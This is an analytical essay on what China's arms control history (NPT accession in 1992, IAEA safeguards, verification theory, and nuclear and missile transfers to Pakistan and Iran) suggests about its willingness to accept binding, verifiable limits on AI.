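# What China's Arms Control Record Says About Its Willingness to Cooperate on AI

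## What a state's arms control record can reveal about AI

China has signed or ratified more than twenty multilateral arms control treaties. It hosts more international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other state. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, reports a total of 701 by the end of 2024. Yet China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear warheads, and it does not publish how many it has.

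By November 2026, comparing AI with arms control had a practical use, because Washington and Beijing were talking about AI. In September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A binding limit, meaning a legal obligation that caps or forbids a capability, would require much more of both sides, and still more if each could check the other's compliance. China has no history of such limits on AI, but it does have a history with other dangerous technologies.

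Observers disagree about what drives that history. On the bad-faith reading, China benefits from other states' restraint and gives up nothing of its own. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) quotes several American officials and analysts who express this view. Gallagher, a scholar at the University of Maryland, is closer to a self-interested and conditional reading, on which China accepts constraints that fit its own ideas about security when it expects other powers to reciprocate. The responsible-power reading is the Chinese government's own account, in which China restrains its forces voluntarily and supports any fair treaty that binds everyone.

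### From signature to inspection

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. By signing, a government announces that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, which in most countries needs domestic approval, it formally consents to carry out the treaty's obligations. A state that comes to a treaty after the signing period has closed can accede, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. China ratified a protocol against firearms trafficking in 2023 and acceded to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. The State Council Information Office lists all three, without distinction, as treaties that China "has joined", so a count of treaties mixes different degrees of commitment.

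A state's consent to an agreement also doesn't settle how others would know whether it complies. Verification is any process the parties use to check compliance, and each step demands more of the state being checked than the last.

1. Declaration. A government announces a policy, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and everyone else has to take its word. A promise of this kind, with no means for others to check it, is declaratory restraint. The understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, belongs here.
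2. Data exchange. Governments hand over figures on budgets, weapons or sites. China has reported its military spending to the United Nations every year since 2007. The recipients can compare the figures with what their own satellites and spies tell them, but they cannot walk in and count.
3. Routine inspection. Foreign or international inspectors make scheduled visits to a site that the state itself has declared. They can catch a false statement about that site. They will not find a site that the state left off its list. China's chemical inspections are of this kind.
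4. Challenge inspection. Another party names a place where it suspects a violation, and inspectors go there at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to ask for one.

States can check compliance with some arms control agreements without sending inspectors into each other's territory. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence for two Cold War agreements, SALT I on long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on defenses against them.

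A state's position on these steps can depend on the legal setting. Gallagher finds a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an integral part of a treaty. But the same experts may object to the same openness when an outside power requests it as a gesture of "transparency" outside a treaty. China's refusal to reveal something in one setting is therefore weak evidence of what it would reveal in the other.

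### What inspectors see besides violations

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control because inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying. Without this problem, arms control should be common, because two rivals could save money on weapons by agreeing to the outcome their arms race would have produced. Fear of secret cheating does not explain its rarity, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

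In their model one state, B, may arm in secret while another, A, watches. In each round B can pay a cost *k* to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. Everyone sees a success. An attempt that fails comes to A's notice with probability τ. B then keeps to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by not racing or fighting, which is the most A can offer B as a reward and then take away. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

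With the made-up values δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 40, B stays honest if A would notice at least 22 percent of failed attempts. If the weapon matters more, so that *G* is 60, and the other values stay the same, A would have to notice at least 44 percent.

Suppose spies and satellites can achieve the lower value of τ but not the higher one. To reach the higher value, B has to let inspectors in, but they also show A how B's bases are laid out and how good its forces are, which improves A's prospects in a war. If B opens up far enough, A does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. A workable agreement needs enough openness to deter B from cheating but not so much that A is tempted to break the deal, and for some weapons no such level may exist.

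Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq had nothing left to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count by espionage. During the Cold War, most deals covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own, and the two sides allowed inspections only in the rare situations where they judged the exposure tolerable.

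None of these cases is about China, though the logic fits a country whose nuclear force is much smaller than its rivals' and is safer if they cannot find it. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, reports that Beijing has long seen most measures to reduce nuclear risk as weakening its ability to strike back after an attack. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, even thinks that an end to Chinese secrecy might be a bad sign, since it could accompany a move away from a defensive posture. So a country may refuse inspectors because it plans to cheat or because it fears what even an honest visit would reveal. It is also easy to read too much into a country's acceptance of inspectors, since opening its chemical plants exposes very little about its missile bases.

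Timing may matter as well. In a 2026 book, Vaynman traces many agreements to uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest. This uncertainty, Vaynman argues, leads rivals that had expected deception to risk agreements with intensive verification, and rivals that had relied on informal understandings to sign lightly monitored ones. If that is right, how closely a treaty is monitored reflects domestic conditions when it was signed as well as its signatories' lasting attitudes.

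### The white paper as a source

Much of the Chinese side of the record is in the white paper that gives the figure of 701 inspections. The State Council Information Office, which speaks for China's cabinet, published this official statement of policy on 27 November 2025. It was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese policy on nuclear weapons in some twenty years. The white paper also covers missiles, biological and chemical weapons, the conventional arms trade, outer space, cyberspace, military AI and export controls, and an annex lists the treaties.

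The State Council Information Office's paper on arms control is also a piece of advocacy. It blames most of what has gone wrong in arms control on "a certain country", plainly the United States, and says that China "strictly complies" with its treaties. It doesn't say how many warheads China has. The Pentagon's estimate, cited by the Arms Control Association, is around 600, and the association finds little in the paper to explain why the force is growing so fast. Instead of numbers, the paper offers what Chinese officials call transparency of intentions, or openness about policy and purpose, and says that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". The passage on the test ban treaty mentions China's early signature and its certified monitoring stations but not that China hasn't ratified the treaty. None of the 26 entries in the annex puts a numerical ceiling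 on weapons that China keeps.

The document's chapter on military AI is less detailed than those on older weapons. Beijing calls for a biological weapons protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" and an internationally verifiable ban on producing nuclear explosive material. On AI, it calls for human control of weapons and a broad international framework, but proposes no data exchange, inspection or cap.

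Dates and inspection counts from a Chinese government source are fairly reliable, because international bodies hold the same records and could contradict a false one. Claims about China's motives and good conduct are less reliable, because the government has an interest in how it is seen. They are still evidence of what Beijing wants others to believe and of positions it would find awkward to abandon.

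### Cheap commitments and costly ones

A long list of treaties is stronger evidence of a state's willingness to cooperate if each treaty was hard to accept. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning its cruelty, its indiscriminate effects or its tendency to destabilize. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but most of the world has given up chemical weapons because they are so much less useful than nuclear ones. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. There are exceptions, such as the treaties Washington and Moscow signed to limit their nuclear forces. Those were easier to reach because only two parties had to agree and the rules governed building in peacetime rather than use in war.

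China's annex includes treaties against military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons on the seabed, and China had no evident plan to put either there. Suppose 95 of every 100 governments willing to accept burdensome limits would sign such a treaty, and 90 of every 100 unwilling governments would too. China's signature would then multiply the odds that it is willing by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A commitment that 60 of every 100 willing governments but only 10 of every 100 unwilling ones would accept would multiply the odds by six.

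The same applies to refusals. If almost any government with an arsenal far smaller than its two main rivals' would turn down a warhead cap, China's refusal is weak evidence about China in particular.

How informative a case is depends on what other states asked of China, who else the commitment bound, how burdensome compliance was, and whether China complied.

A state's arms control record sometimes reveals nothing about its willingness to cooperate on AI. A government cannot refuse a limit that nobody proposed, and it can safely propose one that its rivals are sure to reject. Gallagher notes that China has long championed forms of arms control that have wide international support and that the United States will not accept. These proposals may be sincere, but Beijing has given up little by making them so far.

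Whether a rule also binds other states matters because restraint tends not to last unless it is mutual. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws, the other almost always did too. A government's rejection of a rule that exempts its proposer reveals less about that government than its rejection of a rule that applies equally to all.

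A state that joins an arms control treaty gives up weapons, spends money and exposes itself to inspection, but it may also gain something in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Counting inspections alone therefore overstates China's net sacrifice.

Compliance is the hardest of the four to establish, and any finding is only as reliable as the verification behind it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen. Real intelligence agencies make both mistakes. If a treaty has no inspections, a clean record may mean only that nobody could check. An accusation from a rival's intelligence service may also be wrong, as accusations about Iraq's weapons were before the 2003 invasion.

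## Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992, nearly 24 years after it opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty's text had not changed in that time. The NPT is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it divides its members into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check that their civilian nuclear material is not used to make them. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

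China tested its first bomb in October 1964, early enough for the treaty to recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state. It could have joined in 1968 and kept all its weapons, but it denounced the treaty instead.

### The argument against monopoly

Beijing had worked out its objections five years earlier, in response to a different agreement. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Chinese government responded on 31 July by demanding the abolition of nuclear weapons. The Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* lists the first steps China wanted: an end to all tests, including underground ones, an end to foreign military bases and to trade in nuclear weapons, and nuclear-free zones in several regions.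 On 2 August the premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed a world conference on the plan in his *Letter to All Government Heads* (1963).

The United States and China had no diplomatic relations in 1963, but their envoys met in Warsaw. *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) is the American envoy Cabot's report of their 7 August meeting. The Chinese envoy, Wang, argued that the test ban legalized what the Americans were already doing and restricted countries that had no bomb. He said people everywhere wanted to prevent nuclear war, which was not the same as preventing more countries from having nuclear weapons. Cabot replied that general disarmament was impossible without verification.

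Wang also handed over a draft joint announcement. Under its terms, the two governments would propose a nuclear-free zone for Asia and the Pacific, including China, and the United States would withdraw all its military bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. The United States was never likely to accept this.

Both sides had interests at stake. China was fourteen months away from its first nuclear explosion, an above-ground test of the kind the test ban prohibited. But Chinese suspicions also had some basis. Gallagher counts stopping the Chinese bomb among the earliest aims of arms control between Washington and Moscow, and writes that the Kennedy administration considered preventive military action.

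Beijing defended its first nuclear test on the day of the explosion, in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). The government said that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the test ban, and that China was building its own weapons to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It promised never to use them first. It also argued that the spread of the bomb could help, a position Beijing later abandoned. The government said of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once the countries that opposed them also had the bomb, it argued, nuclear blackmail would work less well and abolition would become more likely.

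The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with a commentary calling it a "thoroughly unequal treaty" (English translation in Peking Review, 1968). In China, the phrase recalls the treaties foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century.

Amid much invective about imperialists and revisionists, the commentator made a fairly precise complaint. The superpowers could keep making and stockpiling nuclear weapons without promising not to use them against countries that had none. Everyone else lost the right to build them in self-defense and accepted restrictions even on civilian nuclear energy. The commentator compared this to letting magistrates burn down houses while forbidding ordinary people to light a lamp. Washington, Moscow and London were also offering "nuclear protection" to countries that signed.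 The commentator thought this would turn those countries into "protectorates" and, by covering India, help encircle China.

Apart from the point about India, none of this described a burden on China itself. Gallagher explains the refusal as a protest against discrimination towards other developing countries, made when Beijing was trying to rally radical forces in the Third World against both superpowers. China already had the bomb, so it could show solidarity by staying out without giving up much.

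### What each step committed China to

China first moved toward the non-proliferation regime through trade. It opened talks with Washington on nuclear cooperation in 1981, and Gallagher traces its 1984 entry into the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to those talks. The IAEA audits nuclear material and inspects the plants that hold it to detect any diversion to weapons, a system known as safeguards. Membership alone did not open any Chinese plant to inspectors. When China offered in September 1985 to put some civilian plants under safeguards, it was the only one of the five nuclear powers with no plants under them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The Soviet Union had received its first inspection a month earlier.

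The offer became a formal agreement, which China signed in September 1988 and which took effect a year later. The French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), shows how much control China kept:

- China draws up the list of facilities, and it can add or remove facilities as it sees fit.
- The IAEA chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.
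- China must consent to each inspector, although the agency's governing board can take up repeated refusals.
- China may withdraw nuclear material from an inspected facility. It has to notify the agency, and the material then drops out of safeguards.
- Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice.

If China lists a reactor and the IAEA selects it, inspectors can detect whether fuel has gone missing without notice. But China can withdraw the fuel from safeguards by notifying the agency, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. (Imported material differs because China has separately declared that it will use such material only for peaceful purposes.) Inspectors therefore learn nothing about the weapons program. Safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons are supposed to cover all nuclear material, whereas the preamble to China's agreement acknowledges that its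 purpose is "necessarily different".

Even this is more than the NPT requires, because the treaty demands safeguards, including inspections, only in countries without nuclear weapons. By 2002 China had nine facilities under safeguards, according to a Chinese statement to an NPT meeting that the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reproduces. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but like China they let the IAEA inspect facilities that they themselves declare, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

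Premier Li Peng announced in August 1991 that China had decided "in principle" to sign the NPT. In November, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991), China told the agency that it would report its exports and imports of nuclear material from then on. Chinese legislators approved membership at the end of December, and China acceded on 9 March 1992.

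Accession gave China three main duties. It must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. It may supply nuclear material and equipment to those states only under safeguards. And it must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, which is now at issue in arguments over its own arsenal. Before joining, China had a declared policy of not advocating, encouraging or engaging in the spread of nuclear weapons. Accession made much of that policy a legal obligation, although disputed transfers to Pakistan and Iran continued. The treaty did not limit the number of Chinese warheads or let anyone inspect them.

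In May 1995 China joined the other members in extending the NPT indefinitely. This added nothing to its duties, and it removed the end date from a treaty that gives China a special status. Before the decision, China had submitted a statement on security assurances under a covering letter, the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Letter Dated 25 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (1995). China's State Council Information Office says the statement contained an unconditional promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, and a commitment to give those countries "positive" assurances, meaning help if someone attacks them with nuclear weapons. In 1968 the *People's Daily* had criticized the superpowers for not making such a promise of non-use, and had scorned their offer of protection, which was similar to the one China made in 1995.

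The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplement to its safeguards, in 1997 to help it find nuclear work that governments fail to declare. China brought its version into force on 28 March 2002, before any other nuclear-weapon state. The protocol gives inspectors access to many more places in countries without nuclear weapons, but China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those countries, which helps the agency check their nuclear activities.

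### Learning or adaptation

In a 1996 article, Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked whether learning or adaptation explained the change in China's arms control policy. A government that learns changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, while one that adapts keeps its beliefs but changes its tactics because its incentives have changed. The two can look the same to outsiders for years, until keeping a commitment requires sacrifice.

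In the official Chinese account, the country learned the treaty's value over time. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, says that in the 1980s China came to realize that the treaty was "essentially beneficial to world peace and development". The Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) calls it the "cornerstone" of the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gallagher offers some independent support for this account. She finds that managers from China's nuclear industry learned accepted export control practices at IAEA meetings, and that leaders came to see the spread of the bomb, particularly to India, as a security problem and no longer as resistance to the great powers. That is a real change from 1964. But the new belief also served China's interests, since a country that has the bomb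 has an obvious interest in keeping its neighbors from getting one.

Beijing's ideas about its own weapons changed much less. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that when Li announced the decision, he said its purpose was to promote "comprehensive prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. This was almost the same wording as in 1964. The 2025 white paper still justifies the Chinese bomb as a way to "break the existing nuclear monopoly". Gallagher argues that Chinese officials changed their position because they believed the superpowers were coming round to Chinese ideas, not because they had learned to think about arms control as Americans do. Washington and Moscow had declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and signed a treaty in 1991 cutting their long-range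 weapons.

Most of the dates fit this explanation. Li made his announcement on 10 August 1991, ten days after the superpowers signed the treaty on long-range weapons. Gallagher also cites their parallel decisions to bring shorter-range nuclear weapons home, including American ones in South Korea. Those decisions came in September and October, too late to explain China's decision in principle, though they may have made the legislators' vote in December easier.

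The privileged status that the NPT gives China does little to explain why it joined when it did, because that status was also on offer in 1968. It does explain why China gave up little by joining once the ideological objection had faded, and why China had good reason to support indefinite extension in 1995. American pressure also explains the timing poorly. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 and made NPT membership a condition of carrying it out in full. China's nuclear industry wanted to accept, but the government waited six more years.

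China also had a reputation to repair after June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. Li announced the decision to Toshiki Kaifu, the prime minister of Japan and the first leader from the Group of Seven to visit China since the killings, and the choice of audience was probably deliberate. But China had already been moving towards the non-proliferation regime for years. According to its Foreign Ministry, China signed the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone in February 1987 and joined a convention on protecting nuclear material in February 1989. It signed its safeguards agreement in between. The need to repair its image may have sped up China's decision to join the treaty, but it didn't start the process.

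France probably mattered more to the final timing. It had also stayed out of the NPT, and its announcement earlier in 1991 that it would join meant China could soon be the only nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. By December, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) was describing China that way and reporting that 140 countries had signed. China then joined almost five months before France, which acceded on 3 August 1992, according to the State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

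The available dates suggest that adaptation is a better explanation than learning for why China joined when it did, since a government could respond to such isolation without changing its mind. Learning is a more plausible explanation for the slower shift of the 1980s, when Beijing stopped treating the spread of nuclear weapons as progress. The best evidence that this shift lasted is China's adoption of the Additional Protocol, which the NPT did not require, though the reporting on foreign deals that it involves is not a heavy burden.

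The dates cannot show what China would have done without the American condition or the French announcement. Johnston raises the same problem with a larger claim in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2021), arguing that the Washington view that engagement with China failed rests partly on a mostly unspoken counterfactual. Gallagher reports that Chinese leaders debated the NPT at length before deciding to join, and a record of that debate would be better evidence of their motives than the order of events.

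## Transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and export controls

Before China joined the NPT in 1992, no treaty barred it from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and it had already helped Pakistan do so. In the 1980s and 1990s it also exported missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. In the decade after joining, China repeatedly promised the United States that it would limit such sales, usually in return for something it wanted, and then wrote missile export controls into law. The government mostly stopped its own transfers, but Chinese companies continued theirs.

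Much of the evidence comes from American intelligence, which has made mistakes about China. In 1993 the United States insisted on a search of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*, which it suspected of carrying chemicals to Iran, and the search found none. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, describes a "long-lasting negative and emotional reaction" in China. Kan worked for the US Congressional Research Service and compiled a chronology of transfers, pledges and sanctions up to the end of 2014.

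### What China supplied

The most detailed account of China's help to Pakistan comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who once ran Pakistan's nuclear weapons program and later sold its technology abroad. Khan wrote that in 1982 a Pakistani military plane left Urumqi, in western China, carrying five stainless-steel boxes that held enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. He traced the deal to Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, according to Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*. Kan reports that, by Khan's account, China also gave Pakistan 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, and the blueprint of a bomb it had already tested. China got centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe.

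The Deccan Herald reported that Khan wrote his notes for Pakistani intelligence after he was detained in January 2004 for illegal nuclear trading. He therefore had a motive to show that governments had approved such deals.

Other evidence supports him on the bomb design. The CIA picked up signs in the late 1970s that China had given Pakistan design information, and later confirmed it, according to a posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, which Strategic Study India republished as *Will Communist China Give Nuclear Aid* (2016). Libya was later found to have weapon-design documents from Pakistan that included material in Chinese. Kan cites press reports that American intelligence identified the design as one China had tested in 1966.

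The evidence for the uranium transfer is Khan's account and statements by US officials, who said they had known of it for decades. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) reports that US officials had once confronted the Chinese privately, and the Chinese denied it. Two former American bomb designers have alleged that China tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990, but there is much less evidence for that claim.

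Chinese diplomats did not always deny outright that China was aiding Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. In 1982 they refused to give Washington an "unequivocal answer" on the question, according to an Archive summary that Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reposted as *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries* (2011).

China's motives in the early 1980s were partly commercial. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's nuclear and missile proliferation briefing *China* (2026), concluded that China had been exporting nuclear materials without IAEA safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". The State Council, China's cabinet, had told its ministries in late 1979 to start selling surpluses, so these early sales followed from a government decision.

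In 1995, when China was already bound by the NPT, a Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets of a type used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The National Security Archive (2004) suggests that Beijing may not have known about the sale, because the central authorities could not always control companies in an increasingly complex market economy. In 1996 the Washington Times published intercepted communications about Chinese nuclear dealings with Pakistan.

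The missile dispute was about whether China had sent Pakistan complete missiles or only parts. Kan writes that China delivered 34 M-11 short-range ballistic missiles in November 1992. The US government deliberated for eight years before formally determining in 2000 that Pakistan had received complete missiles, a finding that raised the question of sanctions.

China's best-documented nuclear transfer to Iran is a 1991 shipment of 1.8 tons of natural uranium, which the IAEA discovered in 2003. An Iranian news agency also acknowledged that Iran had used Chinese uranium hexafluoride in its first enrichment work. A 2002 claim by an Iranian opposition group, that Chinese experts were working at a uranium mine and at a centrifuge site near Isfahan, is less well supported. The CIA confirmed that the group had exposed several secret Iranian facilities, which gives it some credibility but does not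 confirm that Chinese experts worked at them.

### Promises and what they bought

American sanctions and Chinese promises about missiles both referred to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines that several governments adopted in 1987. It mainly restricts exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, and also covers their parts and technology. It is not a treaty, so a country that ignores it breaks no international law, and Washington enforced it through American law instead.

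Kan's chronology shows five rounds of bargaining:

| China's promise | What the United States did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992: to abide by the MTCR, tentatively | In March 1992, waived the sanctions it had placed on two Chinese companies in June 1991 | China delivered the M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| October 1994: reaffirmed the MTCR promise in a joint statement | In November 1994, waived the sanctions it had placed on the aerospace ministry and related bodies in August 1993 | The CIA kept reporting Chinese help to missile programs in Pakistan and Iran |
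| May 1996: not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards | Considered sanctions over nuclear transfers to Pakistan but imposed none | The CIA named China as the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program for the second half of 1996 |
| October 1997: to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | In January 1998, certified China's record, as Congress required before the 1985 nuclear trade agreement could take effect | The CIA judged that the promise appeared to be holding, then dropped that judgment in February 2001 |
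| November 2000: not to help any country develop missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | Waived sanctions and resumed processing licenses for satellite exports | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001 |

China made much the same missile promise three times in nine years, a sign that it had not kept it very well. Part of the problem was that the promise was vague. The State Department said in 1996 that China had committed to controls consistent with both the MTCR's guidelines and its annex, the list of controlled items. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. If China had not accepted the annex, it could ship parts to Pakistan and still say it was keeping its promise.

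The nuclear promises worked better. The 1997 pledge covered a few projects that Washington could identify, and China's nuclear industry stood to gain access to American reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service, China significantly curtailed its nuclear and missile transfers during the 1990s, and the US government now accepts in its reports that the Chinese state has ended its direct involvement.

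Washington had unusual leverage over missile sales because China's space industry wanted American satellites. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, one of the two companies sanctioned in 1991, also launched satellites for foreign customers. Under the Helms Amendment, a US law, sanctions on a single Chinese company could block satellite exports to China's entire state aerospace sector. When the George W. Bush administration sanctioned a Chinese metallurgical equipment company in September 2001 for selling missile technology to Pakistan, it also blocked satellite exports to China for two years.

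The threat of sanctions was weaker where American trade was at stake. In 2003 Washington imposed sanctions on NORINCO, a large state arms maker, that would also have required a ban on an estimated $12 billion of imports from other Chinese state industries. The administration waived the import ban for a year, extended the waiver five times and made it permanent in 2007. It cited no new Chinese concession in return.

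China used its own bargaining power through linkage, making progress in one negotiation depend on another, with Taiwan as the usual subject. After the first President Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, China walked out of Middle East arms control talks. Kan doubts that the F-16 sale caused the M-11 delivery two months later, since China had probably planned it beforehand. In 2000 China reportedly warned that it would continue missile sales if the United States gave Taiwan missile defenses. A Chinese official complained in 2002 that American arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

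China tended to issue its export control rules shortly before summits with the United States. Premier Li Peng signed the nuclear export regulations on 10 September 1997, seven weeks before Jiang Zemin met President Clinton in Washington. Regulations on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and military uses, followed on 17 June 1998, less than two weeks before the two leaders met in Beijing. China published its missile export controls on 25 August 2002, as a senior American diplomat was arriving to prepare for another summit, and its controls on biological goods on 14 October, eleven days before that summit.

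Kan concludes that China treated nonproliferation more as part of its relationship with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. In Johnston's terms, this looks more like adaptation than learning. But China kept the rules after the summits and later passed a general Export Control Law. In December 2024 it introduced new regulations and a control list for dual-use goods.

### The supplier clubs

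Exporting countries also coordinate their rules through informal groups. China joined the Zangger Committee, which deals with nuclear trade under the NPT, in October 1997. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter, and its members may sell reactors only to countries that have all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan does not meet this condition, called full-scope safeguards.

When China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, a power reactor it had built at Chashma in Pakistan had been running since 2001. China signed a contract for a second reactor there on 5 May 2004, and the group admitted it on 28 May. Contracts signed before a country joined were exempt from the full-scope rule. The Bush administration supported China's application, although Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf told Congress that the administration had not seen the new contract or received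 full information on the projects China wanted to exempt.

China then agreed to build more reactors at Chashma. In 2010 its Foreign Ministry said that the third and fourth reactors there were based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, and Beijing pointed out that they would be under IAEA safeguards. American officials replied that China needed a special exemption, like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group had given India in 2008, and decided to vote against it. China went ahead anyway. The Congressional Research Service now counts five Chinese reactors at Chashma, and the United States accepts only two of them as consistent with China's commitments.

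Inspectors monitor the Chashma reactors, so these sales are more a breach of a supplier rule, as the United States interprets it, than a direct contribution to Pakistan's weapons. Chinese help with Pakistan's Khushab reactor, which makes plutonium without safeguards, would be more serious. Reports in 1994 and 2000 suggested such help, but Clinton administration officials denied that China was involved in the site's heavy water plant, though they admitted they did not know where the plant came from.

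China also applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not accept it. American critics had argued that membership would exempt China from some sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions. China's 2002 control list closely follows the MTCR's, but its regulations leave out the MTCR's strong presumption against exporting the larger missiles. China's State Council Information Office now mentions only "contacts" with the regime, and says that universal, negotiated agreements deal with proliferation better than groups of suppliers do. It also complains that some countries use export controls to hold back developing ones, which recalls the *People's Daily*'s objection to the NPT in 1968.

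### Karl Lee and the rocket fuel shipments

By 2002, China had laws it could use against exporters. The best-known test of whether it would enforce them was the businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee. Lee traded through LIMMT, a company in the port city of Dalian, and a changing set of front companies. The United States sanctioned him or his businesses 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile proliferation in Iran, and New York prosecutors indicted him in 2009. In April 2014, the United States unsealed a federal indictment and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. China had not arrested him by then, although foreign reporters had managed to contact him.

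Beijing also left exporters other than Lee alone. In 2022 the United States raised a number of missile-related export cases with China, and the State Department reported the next year that most remained unresolved. In April 2026 the department said Chinese entities were Iran's primary source for a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missiles.

Rocket fuel is now the most conspicuous of these exports. Sodium perchlorate is the main raw material for ammonium perchlorate, which makes up 70 percent of the fuel in most of Iran's solid-fueled ballistic missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Two Iranian Boxships Under Way With Suspected Rocket Fuel Cargoes* (2026). In January 2025 the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that two Iranian ships docked in China, the *Golbon* and the *Jairan*, were carrying 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate. FDD's *Ships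 in China Loaded With Missile Fuel Ingredients Prepare to Set Sail* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, estimated that this was enough for hundreds of missiles.

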